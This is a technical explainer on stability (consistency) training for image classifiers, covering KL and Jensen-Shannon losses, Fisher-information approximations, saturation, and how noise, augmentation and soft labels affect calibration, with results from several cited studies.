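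Adjusting the weights πᵢ in the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives a compromise between other losses. Englesson and Azizpour (2021) show in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* that the rescaled divergence between a label and a prediction approaches cross-entropy as the weight on the label approaches 0, and half the total absolute difference between the two as that weight approaches 1. The same formula can compare clean and perturbed predictions. With very little weight on the clean prediction, the rescaled divergence is close to the KL from clean to perturbed. With nearly all the weight there, it is roughly the reverse KL multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the weight approaches 1. Englesson and Azizpour also prove that the divergence among a label and the predictions for several altered copies of an input is exactly the sum of two terms,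 one comparing the label with the average prediction and the other comparing the predictions with each other. A single formula can therefore serve as both label loss and stability loss.

### What the loss penalises when the noise is small

For small changes these distances all measure the same thing, apart from constant factors and the extra entropy in cross-entropy. KL is zero when nothing changes and is never negative, so it has no first-order term and grows with the square of the change. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives the formula for a small change Δz in the raw scores:

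KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Δz

diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression is half the variance of the score changes across classes, with each class weighted by its probability. If every score rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because such a shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

The next step links scores to pixels. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. Small input noise δ changes the scores by about Jδ, so

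KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ, with F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

F is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. It measures how fast the class probabilities change as the image changes in each direction.

For Gaussian noise with variance σ² on every pixel, independent between pixels, the products of different pixels' noise average to zero. Only the diagonal of F remains, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace, tr F:

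expected KL ≈ (σ²/2) · tr F

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, derive this for a method that uses the true KL from clean to noisy. They draw σ at random between 0 and σ_max, which changes the factor to σ²_max/6.

*An information upper bound for probability sensitivity* (2022) shows that reversing the KL gives the same approximation. For the two-way Jensen-Shannon divergence, the approximation is a quarter as large, because each prediction is half as far from the average as from the other prediction, and halving the distance quarters the KL.

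The score changes in the fox example are too large for the approximation to be accurate. It gives 0.144, while the true values are 0.227 and 0.314 for the two directions. With score changes a tenth as large, it gives 0.00144, and the true values are 0.00151 and 0.00159.

The factor of four matters when comparing published results. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis replaced KL with Jensen-Shannon in their method and concluded that KL was better. With Jensen-Shannon, an 18-layer network's RMS calibration error on noisy images rose from 5.6% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0% to 12.0% on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy on them fell by 1.6 and 2.3 points. But they don't report adjusting the stability weight, and at the same weight a two-way Jensen-Shannon loss is only about a quarter as strong. When they cut the weight from 0.2 to 0.05 in a separate test with KL, accuracy on noisy images fell by 1.1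 and 2.3 points. Most of KL's apparent advantage could therefore come from a stronger penalty.

The same caution applies to Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that the two-way Jensen-Shannon loss does worse than the three-way loss, and that a fourth prediction adds little. For small independent noise, the three-way loss is about 1.8 times as strong as the two-way loss at the same weight. This number is only a rough guide because their alterations are neither small nor pure noise, but a fair comparison would still tune the weight separately for each version.

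### Flattening and saturation

With two classes the trace has a simple form. Let s be the difference between the two raw scores, p the probability of the first class, and ∇s the gradient of s with respect to the input, whose length says how steeply the score changes as the picture changes. Then

expected KL ≈ (σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇s‖²

Training can make this product small either by flattening the function, so that noise barely changes the score, or by driving p towards 0 or 1 (saturation), where even a large change in the score hardly affects the probability. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99.

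Saturation can lower the stability loss even when the function becomes steeper. Suppose s = 2, which gives a confidence of 88%, and training doubles all the scores. Accuracy does not change, but the gradient doubles, so its square is four times as large. At the same time, the confidence rises to 98% and p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 to 0.018, so the expected KL drops by about a third.

Larger scores reduce the expected KL only when confidence is above about 92%. Below that, they increase it. For example, doubling the scores from s = 1, a confidence of 73%, more than doubles the expected KL. In this range the stability loss counteracts the label loss, which encourages larger scores on correctly classified pictures. Above 92%, both losses fall as the scores grow. Whether a stability loss improves calibration therefore depends partly on how confident the network already is on its training pictures.

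Measures of robustness that use F have the same blind spot. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose the largest eigenvalue of F, which gives the effect of the most damaging small change, as a robustness score for networks. Its upper bound is

λ_max(F) ≤ 2 · maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) · ‖J‖²

(Their theorem omits the factor of 2, but it is needed, and their entry for the softmax function includes it.) They describe highly confident predictions as a stable and robust region, but by this standard a network that is wrong with 99.9% confidence also looks very robust.

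Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis found that the label loss of a real network had smaller gradients and lower curvature after stability training than after ordinary training. This doesn't show whether saturation caused the change, because for a correctly labelled picture with two classes, the gradient of the label loss has length (1 − p)‖∇s‖, which also shrinks when the network saturates. Their calibration results suggest that saturation wasn't the main cause. It would probably have raised overconfidence, but overconfidence error on clean pictures fell from 2.9% with ordinary training to 2.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 5.7% to 4.1% on CIFAR-100.

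### When the Fisher matrix equals the loss curvature

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also state that F is identical to the Hessian of the label loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input. On this view, a stability loss directly minimises the curvature of the label loss. The full Hessian has a second term:

Hessian = F + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ∇²zₖ contains the second derivatives of the raw score for class k. The claim holds where this term vanishes, as it does when the scores are locally linear in the input. The proof starts from a formula in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), which explains that the matrix is the Hessian of a modified loss in which a linear approximation replaces the network.

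The condition is less restrictive than it sounds for many image networks. If a network's only nonlinear parts are ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small patch, then the network is made of linear pieces and the claim is exact inside each one. But realistic noise can move an image across several pieces, and neither matrix includes the effect of the kinks between them. In networks with smooth nonlinear units, the second term is small only where the predicted probabilities are already close to the label. None of this affects the formula for the expected KL, which uses only the first derivatives of the scores.

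### The kind of robustness that training aims for

Zheng and colleagues state that their goal is for the distance between two pictures to be small if and only if the distance between their outputs is small. Similar pictures should get similar outputs, but the converse is undesirable because two very different photographs of foxes should also get similar outputs. The training objective allows this.

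Erichson and colleagues give a more careful definition. Choose a way to measure the size of a change to the input, a radius r and a tolerance ε. A network f is robust in their sense if, for every input x and every change δ,

‖δ‖ ≤ r implies D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ ε

Inputs within a given distance of each other must get class probabilities within a given divergence ε. In the fox example the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.064, so the network fails this test for ε = 0.05 at any radius that includes the noisy copy.

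They distinguish this requirement from the more familiar one that the predicted class stay the same on correctly classified inputs. The fox example meets the familiar requirement but not this one. Conversely, a change from 51% fox and 49% dog to 49% fox and 51% dog flips the prediction, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008.

Stability training encourages this kind of robustness but does not guarantee it. The definition covers every change within the radius, while training lowers the average divergence over sampled perturbations of the training pictures. If the average divergence for a picture is 0.01, at most a tenth of its noisy copies can have a divergence above 0.1, but nothing limits how large the divergence is for those copies. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis derive a bound on the probability of a large change under Gaussian noise, but it contains the factor 2ᵈ, where d is the number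 of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072 and the factor is about 10⁹²⁵, so the bound is useless unless the gradients are extremely small.

Zhang and colleagues note that the rank of the Fisher matrix is no higher than the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, this means that at most ten independent directions out of 3,072 affect the probabilities, to this order of approximation. Random noise spreads its energy over all 3,072 directions, so a change of the same length in the worst direction produces at least 300 times the average KL from the noise, as long as both changes are small enough for the approximation to hold.

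## Why stable probabilities tend to be calibrated, and when they are not

A stability loss compares two outputs of the same network and does not depend on how often the network is right, so any effect on calibration must be indirect. Three arguments for such an effect follow from the definitions of the losses and of calibration. They are derivations rather than published findings, although *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) suggests a version of the last one without testing it.

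### Transfer from clean to perturbed inputs

If a network gives every noisy picture exactly the class probabilities it gives the clean original, every calibration measure has the same value on both sets. This is because a perturbation, by definition, doesn't change the correct label, so each prediction has the same confidence and the same outcome as before. A network that is 85% confident and 83% accurate on clean pictures has the same confidence and accuracy on noisy ones. Stability doesn't correct poor calibration, so a network that is 95% confident and 80% accurate on clean pictures is 15 points overconfident on both sets.

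Real networks are only roughly stable, and binned ECE can jump after tiny changes, so the approximate version of the argument needs smooth calibration error. Because of the limits on its weights, moving one class's probability p by a small amount changes that class's error by at most twice that amount. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality, which Khazem also uses, limits how far p can move for a given KL divergence. Together they give

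smooth error on perturbed inputs ≤ smooth error on clean inputs + √(2 · average KL)

An average KL of 0.01 allows up to 14 extra percentage points of error. Guaranteeing no more than 2 extra points requires an average KL of at most 0.0002. The bound is a worst case, but it means that a small stability loss is weak evidence of good calibration on perturbed inputs.

The argument also requires every class probability to be stable, not just the highest one. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, point out that one of their own stability measures doesn't check this. It compares only the highest probability before and after a perturbation, so it counts a switch from 90% fox to 90% dog as no change.

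Partial stability can make calibration worse. In Su and colleagues' experiment, corruption lowered accuracy by about 30 points and confidence by 18.6 points, which added about 11 points of overconfidence. A training method that halved the fall in confidence but reduced the fall in accuracy only to 25 points would make the network more stable by both measures, but corruption would then add almost 16 points of overconfidence.

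Stable predictions can also be wrong. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes, such as small rotations, noise and JPEG compression, to the test images of many networks. On a set of retinal scans, many wrong predictions stayed the same under all six changes. Retraining the whole network on the scans did not remove the pattern. Part of it came from a difference in class frequencies between the training and test sets, and correcting for that closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and stability. A stability loss can't penalize these errors because the network makes the same error on the clean image and its perturbed copy.

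### Soft targets

Transfer requires the noisy picture to still contain all the evidence. Noise often removes some of it, and two pictures that differed when clean become impossible to tell apart. The network must then give both noisy copies the same probabilities, so it can't match both clean predictions if they differ.

Suppose the clean predictions p(x) are fixed and training minimises the average KL from clean to perturbed. For a given noisy picture x′, only one part of this average depends on the noisy prediction q. It is −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln qₖ, where p̄ is the average clean prediction over all the clean pictures that could have produced x′, weighted by how likely each one is. This expression is smallest when q equals p̄:

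best q(x′) = average of p(x), given x′

This average is the true probability of each class given the noisy picture if the clean predictions are the true probabilities and if the noise, given the clean picture, does not depend on the label. Random Gaussian noise meets the second condition. A worst-case perturbation chosen using the label does not, because it then contains information about the class.

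For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of blurry picture, and 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second show a cat. If noise makes the two kinds indistinguishable, the correct probability that a noisy picture shows a cat is the average, 60%. Minimizing the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one gives exactly this probability.

The reverse KL gives 0.663 because it averages the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probabilities, which gives extreme predictions too much influence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.624) and the symmetrised KL (0.632) fall between this value and the correct answer. If the first probability were 0.999 instead of 0.9, the correct answer would be 0.65, but the reverse KL would give 0.95. These errors are a reason to prefer the KL from clean to perturbed when the perturbation destroys information.

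In this example, the network's confidence falls even though the loss penalises differences between its predictions on clean and noisy pictures. Its confidence on the clean pictures was 90% for the first kind and 70% (for "not a cat") for the second, but it is 60% on the noisy ones. The stability loss can't fall below 0.205, the average amount of information about the class that the noise has destroyed.

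Ordinary data augmentation leads to the same best prediction. If the noisy pictures keep their original labels, 60% of them are labeled "cat", so the label loss is smallest at 0.60. With unlimited data, the stability loss therefore has no advantage over augmentation in this example. It does have an advantage when data is limited, because its targets of 0.3 and 0.9 vary less than labels of 0 and 1. For a random sample of 100 noisy pictures, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points for the average label and 3.0 for the average soft target.

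### One network in both roles

Stability training uses the network's own predictions on clean inputs as targets, and these usually differ from the true probabilities. On the training images, they are often close to 0 or 1. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, mention in a footnote that networks easily overfit their training data and reach confidences near 100% on it.

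Soft targets lose most of their advantage when the network fits its training pictures so closely that its clean predictions are near 100% for the correct class. At 100%, the KL from clean to noisy reduces to −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives the correct class on the noisy copy. Augmentation would apply the same label loss to that copy, so stability training becomes the same as training on the clean and noisy pictures with their original labels. Soft targets should therefore help most when the network has not fitted its training pictures too closely, for instance early in training or on a very large dataset.

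If the gradient also flows through the clean output, the clean predictions move away from their correct values. In the cat example with a stability weight of 1, the two losses balance when the clean predictions are 77% and 46%, instead of 90% and 30%, and the noisy prediction is 61%. Predictions on the noisy pictures are still almost perfectly calibrated, but the network is underconfident on both kinds of clean picture. At a weight of 0.1 the bias is small, with clean predictions of 88% and 33%. Stopping the gradient through the clean output avoids this bias if the network can represent all three predictions separately.

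### A price on confidence

The two arguments so far don't explain why stability training would improve calibration on clean images. An explanation can start from the scale of the raw scores, which affects the confidence but not the predicted classes. Training can change this scale by adjusting the last layer alone, so once training has converged, the derivative of the total loss with respect to the scale must be zero. Otherwise, a slightly larger or smaller scale would reduce the loss.

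With two classes, let t be the size of the difference between the raw scores, and let "correct" be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average of t · (confidence − correct) = −α · D′

Here α is the stability weight and D′ is the rate at which the stability loss rises with the scale. Without a stability loss the right-hand side is zero. Confidence then matches accuracy on the training data, on an average that gives more weight to predictions with large scores. If the stability loss rises with the scale, the right-hand side is negative and the network is underconfident on its training data. In effect, the stability loss puts a price on confidence. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can have a similar effect, and the formula leaves it out.)

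Suppose a network is right on 80% of its training pictures, gives all of them the same score difference, and noise always halves that difference. Without a stability loss, training settles at a confidence of 80%. With a stability loss that uses the KL divergence from clean to noisy predictions and has a weight of 1, it settles at 75.5%. Networks are usually less accurate on new pictures than on their training pictures. If this one is right on 75% of new pictures, the stability loss leaves it almost perfectly calibrated on them, whereas ordinary training would have left it 5 points overconfident. If it is still right on 80%, the stability loss leaves it 4.5 points underconfident. The stability loss doesn't measure accuracy on new pictures, so unless someone tunes its weight on held-out pictures, it is partly luck whether it cancels the overconfidence or overshoots.

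This mechanism can fail when the probabilities saturate. In the same example, the KL rises with the scale until confidence reaches about 95% and then falls, so beyond that point the stability loss rewards higher confidence.

The problem is worst for a network that gets all its training pictures right, because larger scores always reduce its label loss. In the example, the stability loss can stop confidence from rising towards 100% only if its weight is above about 3.9. At a weight of 5, a network that starts with low confidence settles at 77%, which is far too low if it is right on nearly all new pictures. If the same network starts above 92%, its confidence keeps rising. Adding a stability loss late in training may therefore fail to correct a network that is already very confident. Real networks would probably show a less abrupt change, since the effect of noise differs between pictures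 and training can also flatten the function.

An experiment by Khazem gives some support to the idea that the stability loss penalizes confidence. One comparison uses ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small modern image network, on CIFAR-100. Copies perturbed with mild Gaussian noise and blur entered training only through the KL from clean to perturbed, with a weight of 0.5, so no perturbed copy was trained against a label. On clean pictures, ECE fell from 19.3% to 14.3%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 75.5% to 76.2%. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell from about 95% to 91%. Transfer can't explain the lower ECE, because it only carries the network's calibration on clean pictures over to perturbed ones. The comparison separates the stability loss from augmentation, but it covers one network on one dataset, and most of the calibration error remained.

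Khazem suggests that the stability loss discourages extreme raw scores, but reports no scores for a network trained with that loss alone. The full method also includes a penalty that pushes the correct class's score above the highest score among the other classes. With both terms, the raw scores of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 were slightly larger overall than after ordinary training (13.1 against 12.4), yet its ECE was much lower (3.1% against 24.6%), so smaller scores can't fully explain the improvement. The score measurements also need some caution because the paper gives the same average margins, 2.31 and 3.64, for two different networks.

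### Inputs that are easy to change

Qin and colleagues looked for a link between stability and calibration in networks that had no stability training. For each test image, they searched for the smallest worst-case perturbation that changed the predicted class. They ranked the images by the size of this perturbation, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. The networks they used were 91.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet.

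Average confidence was higher than accuracy in all ten groups on all three datasets. The gap was generally larger for fragile pictures, whose predictions were easy to change, and ECE was close to zero for pictures whose predictions were hardest to change. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the most fragile tenth of its pictures was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues think this may be due to the larger training set and less overfitting. The probabilities for fragile pictures also varied more between networks trained from different random starting points.

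It is tempting to conclude that making predictions more stable would improve their calibration. But the same pattern can arise in a network whose only fault is that all its raw scores are too large. Suppose they are twice as large as they should be in a two-class problem:

| Score difference | Stated confidence | Correct confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 points |
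| 8 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 1.8 points |

Pictures with a large score difference usually need a large perturbation to change their predicted class, and here they are well calibrated. Pictures with a moderate difference are easier to flip and badly calibrated. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks again for pictures close to the class boundary, which would also explain the ImageNet exception. Halving all the scores would fix the calibration completely without changing any predicted class, so the smallest perturbation that flips each picture would stay the same.

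Temperature scaling can improve a network's calibration without making any of its predictions harder to flip. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, it removed most of the calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images, reducing ECE from 2.49% to 0.80%.

Kalita and Singh provide further evidence that the link mostly reflects the score difference. They prove that a perturbation can flip a prediction only if the difference between the two highest scores is at most √2 times the size of the change in the scores. A prediction that flips easily therefore has a small score difference, scores that move a lot, or both. Among clean images with similar score differences, how much the scores moved barely helped to tell right predictions from wrong ones (AUROC 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their perturbations were mild and random rather than worst-case, and they studied errors rather than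 calibration, so the result doesn't settle whether the same is true of Qin and colleagues' ranking.

But on CIFAR-10-C images that already contained noise, where the clean confidence was itself misleading, stability under further perturbation predicted errors better than the score difference did. This advantage grew with the network's overconfidence, though it did not carry over to types of corruption missing from the data used to fit the error detector.

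Qin and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, but it doesn't make predictions more stable. It adjusts the labels instead. Label smoothing replaces the usual target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes. Their version divides the training pictures into ten groups by how easy they are to flip, and gives each group its own amount of smoothing. After every pass through the data, it compares confidence with accuracy in the matching group of held-out pictures and lowers the target if the network is overconfident there:

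new target = old target − step size · (confidence − accuracy)

With a step size of 0.005 and overconfidence of 20 percentage points, the target falls from 1 to 0.999 after one pass. If the overconfidence stayed at that level, the target would reach 0.9 after 100 passes.

| ECE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
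| Same smoothing for all, chosen by search | 1.07% | 2.76% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Same smoothing for all, adjusted in training | 1.23% | 2.65% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Separate smoothing for each group | 0.64% | 2.27% | 6.4% | 6.9% |

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C columns come from different networks. The last two rows show that the grouping itself helps, especially on corrupted pictures. Confidence could not have provided the same grouping because it is near 100% for almost every training picture. The new method does not always beat temperature scaling, however. On CIFAR-100-C, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ordinary training from 18.2% to 14.0%. The new method reached 14.2% when it ranked the pictures once in advance, and 13.2% when it repeated the search during training, which is much slower.

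The method trains only on clean pictures and uses no stability loss. Its success shows that fragility is a useful sign of where a network should be less confident, but not that removing the fragility would make the network calibrated. A direct test would be to train two networks on the same perturbed pictures, add a stability loss to only one, and compare their calibration.

### The case for lowering confidence on perturbed inputs

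A serious objection to stability as a goal is that a degraded picture contains less information, so a network should be less confident about it. A loss that holds the network's probabilities constant therefore seems to be the wrong objective. The soft-target argument only partly answers this objection. It predicts that confidence falls when noise makes pictures with different clean predictions look alike. But if the network has memorised its training pictures and is 99% confident on all of them, the target for every noisy copy is also 99%.

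Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, make the objection for worst-case perturbations. Ordinary training on such perturbations asks for full confidence in the correct class everywhere within a small distance ε of each picture. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network has no sensible way to extend this beyond ε, and that high confidence in arbitrary regions is not meaningful anyway. Their method instead reduces the target as the perturbation grows:

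target = λ · label + (1 − λ) / K, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖ / ε)¹⁰

K is the number of classes and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. With no perturbation the target is the ordinary label, and at distance ε it gives every class the same probability.

They illustrate the benefit with a problem that has only two possible inputs, which are exactly ε apart and belong to different classes. Each input is therefore a permitted perturbation of the other. If training requires every perturbed input to keep its original label, each input is assigned both labels, and the best the model can do is misclassify the rarer one. If the rarer input makes up 30% of cases, the error is 30%. With the decaying target the error is zero, because a perturbation of size ε no longer carries any label. This criticism is valid for perturbations that are too large, but it doesn't apply to perturbations in the strict sense,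 which leave the correct label unchanged.

The target confidence falls much faster than the perturbation removes information from the picture. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Stutz and colleagues, ε was 0.03, on pixel values from 0 to 1. At a tenth of that distance, λ is 0.35 and the target for the correct class is only 41%, although no pixel has changed by as much as one brightness level of an ordinary image file. At half the distance, the target is about 10%, the same as guessing. The low targets make more sense as a warning signal, and Stutz and colleagues use them that way, rejecting every prediction below a confidence threshold set to keep 99% of the network's correct predictions on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, 8.5% of the accepted predictions were wrong, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training.

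Those figures measure how well a threshold filters out mistakes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, measured the calibration of networks trained in the same way and compared it with that of their own method, AutoLabel. AutoLabel also lowers the target as the perturbation grows, but it learns how much to lower it. It sorts the perturbations by strength, applies each strength to held-out images, and lowers the target for that strength when the network is overconfident on them.

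| ECE on corrupted pictures | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.8% | 17.6% |
| Worst-case perturbations of varying size, full labels | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| The same, with Stutz and colleagues' fixed decay | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| The same, with AutoLabel | 6.5% | 6.2% |

Calibration with the fixed decay was no better than with full labels on CIFAR-10-C and clearly worse on CIFAR-100-C. The fixed decay also reduced accuracy on the corrupted images to below that of ordinary training on both datasets. AutoLabel's learned targets gave much better calibration, at about the same accuracy as full labels. Lowering confidence can therefore improve calibration a great deal, but the size of the reduction has to be based on measurement.

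The same was true for ordinary augmentation. With the mixed augmentations of AugMix, AutoLabel reduced ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 10.9% to 4.2%, while equal smoothing for all pictures reached 6.5%. On ImageNet-C the gain was much smaller, from 4.9% to 4.2%. Since AutoLabel trains with the label loss on augmented pictures, these results show that giving full labels to distorted pictures harms calibration, but they don't test the stability loss. They do suggest that the stability loss lacks information about how often the network is wrong on new distorted pictures. If a network is 99% confident on its clean training pictures but only 60% accurate on heavily distorted held-out ones, AutoLabel lowers the target, while a stability loss does not.

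Human vision offers another way to set the amount. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, start from a study in which people still recognised objects well when about half of each object was hidden, but did rapidly worse beyond that. When they crop a training picture so that only a fraction v is visible, they set the target for the correct class to

target = 1 − (1 − chance) · (1 − v)²

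On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, a picture that is 80% visible gets a target of 96%, one that is 50% visible gets 75%, and one that is 20% visible gets 37%. Combining these targets with other augmentations more than halved ECE and improved accuracy.

*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to rotation, changes of colour and brightness, noise and other transformations. Softer labels often helped when training used a single kind of transformation, but the benefit disappeared when it used many kinds together. Strong softening also reduced accuracy on corrupted images. When the target could fall as low as chance, accuracy dropped from 62.6% to 60.0% on corrupted images from CIFAR-100, and from 31.0% to 26.4% on those from a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Siedel and colleagues suggest that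 very uncertain labels prevent a network from learning to recognise objects despite the distortion. They measured accuracy but not calibration, so their results don't show whether the probabilities improved.

All these softened labels spread the removed probability evenly over the classes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is crude, because a mostly hidden truck is more likely to be some other vehicle than an animal. A stability loss can provide a better target. If the clean prediction is 70% truck, 28% bus and 2% everything else, the noisy copy gets a target with the same structure, and nobody has to specify which classes resemble each other. This works only while the clean predictions are soft enough to show those resemblances.

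## Choosing the perturbations: random noise, transformations or worst-case changes

A stability loss compares clean pictures with perturbed copies. A training program can make the copies at random, for instance by adding noise or rotating the picture, or it can search for the small change that alters the network's output most. Random copies take little computation to make, but searching makes training take several times as much computation and tends to leave the network underconfident.

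### Six distortions on one network

Laermann and colleagues tested six kinds of distortion on ResNet-18 with their 200-class subset of ImageNet. They trained the network normally for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), then fine-tuned it for ten more with either stability training or data augmentation. Each run used one distortion at one strength.

| Distortion | Change to the picture | Strengths in training | Strength judged realistic |
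|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Independent noise on every pixel | σ from 0.01 to 1 | 0.05 |
| JPEG compression | Lossy compression | Quality from 90 to 10 | 30 |
| Thumbnail resizing | Reduction to a small square, then enlargement | Side from 20 to 200 pixels | 150 |
| Fast gradient sign method | Shift of every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss | ε from 0.001 to 1 | 0.001 |
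| Rotation | Random angle up to a maximum | Maximum from 0 to 180 degrees | 30 |
| Random cropping | Random shift of the cropped area | Up to 15 pixels | 3 |

As in the Gaussian-noise test, stability training depended less on its settings than augmentation did. It also did less harm on distortions absent from training. In one test, the training copies were thumbnails and the test pictures had JPEG artifacts. Even the best augmented network was nearly 10% less accurate than the network before fine-tuning, while stability training did not reduce accuracy.

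On all four noise-like distortions (the first four rows), stability training worked best when its copies contained Gaussian noise. Augmentation worked best when the training distortion matched the test distortion. Gaussian noise is therefore a sensible default for someone who doesn't know what kind of distortion to expect, but training on noise-like distortions brought no noticeable gain on rotated or shifted pictures.

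Stability training on rotated copies with the symmetrised KL divergence was the most accurate method for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but at its worst settings it made the network less accurate on unrotated images than before fine-tuning. Adding Gaussian noise to the training mix did not spoil the result on rotations, so one network can be trained on both.

All the random distortions take almost no time to compute. The second pass through the network adds most of the time, and it also takes extra memory because the program has to keep both sets of outputs at once.

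Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, found that stability training can do more harm than this. They made the copies with Gaussian noise, but their stability loss compares features in the network's second-to-last layer instead of class probabilities. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, photographed house numbers (SVHN), and their own collection of road pictures labelled dry, wet or icy.

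| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Noisy pictures only | Clean and noisy pictures | Stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 92.7% | 89.6% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| House numbers, clean | 95.7% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Roads, clean | 96.8% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Roads, reduced resolution | 92.4% | 86.6% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Roads, patches hidden | 89.9% | 80.2% | 87.9% | 81.0% |

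Stability training helped with reduced resolution but made results almost nine points worse when random patches hid up to half of the picture. The road test set has only about 380 pictures, but a gap of nine points is too large to be chance. Part of the harm may come from using a loss that matches features, which is stricter than matching probabilities because quite different features can produce the same probabilities. A network that has become stable under noise still needs testing on the other kinds of damage that will occur in use.

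Neither of these studies measured calibration. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) measured it for many ways of adding randomness to training, but did not isolate a stability loss. Ferianc and colleagues gave each method 50 tuning trials on held-out data, then retrained with the best settings three times. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, random cropping and flipping cut ECE by half to two-thirds, as did AugMix. On corrupted pictures, most methods still reduced errors, but ECE generally did not improve.

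They also ranked the methods by error and by ECE, on clean and on corrupted pictures. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between the clean and corrupted rankings was 0.86 for error but only 0.50 for ECE. Someone who picks a perturbation by its ECE on clean pictures may therefore choose badly for corrupted ones. The best settings for input noise on one image dataset also often worked less well on another.

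### Gaussian noise of varying strength

The clearest calibration results for random noise come from Diverse Gaussian Noise (DiGN), a method by Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis. For each noisy copy of a training picture, the program draws a noise level σ at random between zero and a maximum, then adds Gaussian noise of that level to every pixel. It then averages the KL divergences from the clean prediction to the noisy ones. A couple of copies per picture are enough, so a training step needs about three forward passes instead of one.

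The noise level varies because a network can adapt to one fixed level and then do poorly at others. Consistent with this, a competing method that trains with label loss on noisy images at a fixed σ of 0.1 had an ECE of 7.5% on noisy CIFAR-10 images, while the same loss with σ drawn between 0 and 0.2 gave 5.0%. But the competing method also averages its predictions over ten noisy copies at test time, which may explain part of the difference.

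To measure the effect of the stability loss, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also trained networks on the same kind of noise with the label loss alone. In the notation of the 2016 objective, the two loss formulas are:

stability training: L₀(x) + λ · average KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ))

noise augmentation: average L₀(x + δ)

Here δ is the noise and λ is the stability weight, which was 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for CIFAR-100. The table shows ECE for ResNet-18, with accuracy in brackets. The noisy pictures contain impulse, shot and speckle noise, but not Gaussian noise, because the networks trained on it.

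| | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Stability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 3.3% (94.3%) | 4.2% (91.6%) | 3.1% (93.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 29.3% (60.3%) | 5.0% (89.9%) | 3.9% (90.9%) |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 7.0% (75.8%) | 10.3% (67.8%) | 5.4% (72.8%) |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 31.5% (30.6%) | 10.8% (65.5%) | 7.8% (68.4%) |

Most of the improvement on noisy images comes from training on noisy images, whichever loss uses them. Augmentation alone removes 24 of the 29 points of calibration error on CIFAR-10 and 21 of the 31 on CIFAR-100. Stability training removes 1.1 points more than augmentation on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 more on CIFAR-100. These differences are several times larger than the spread between the three training runs behind each figure, which was about 0.2 points.

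The contrast is sharper on clean CIFAR-100 pictures, where augmentation worsened calibration relative to ordinary training and stability training improved it. This fits the idea that training on degraded pictures with full labels pushes a network towards overconfidence.

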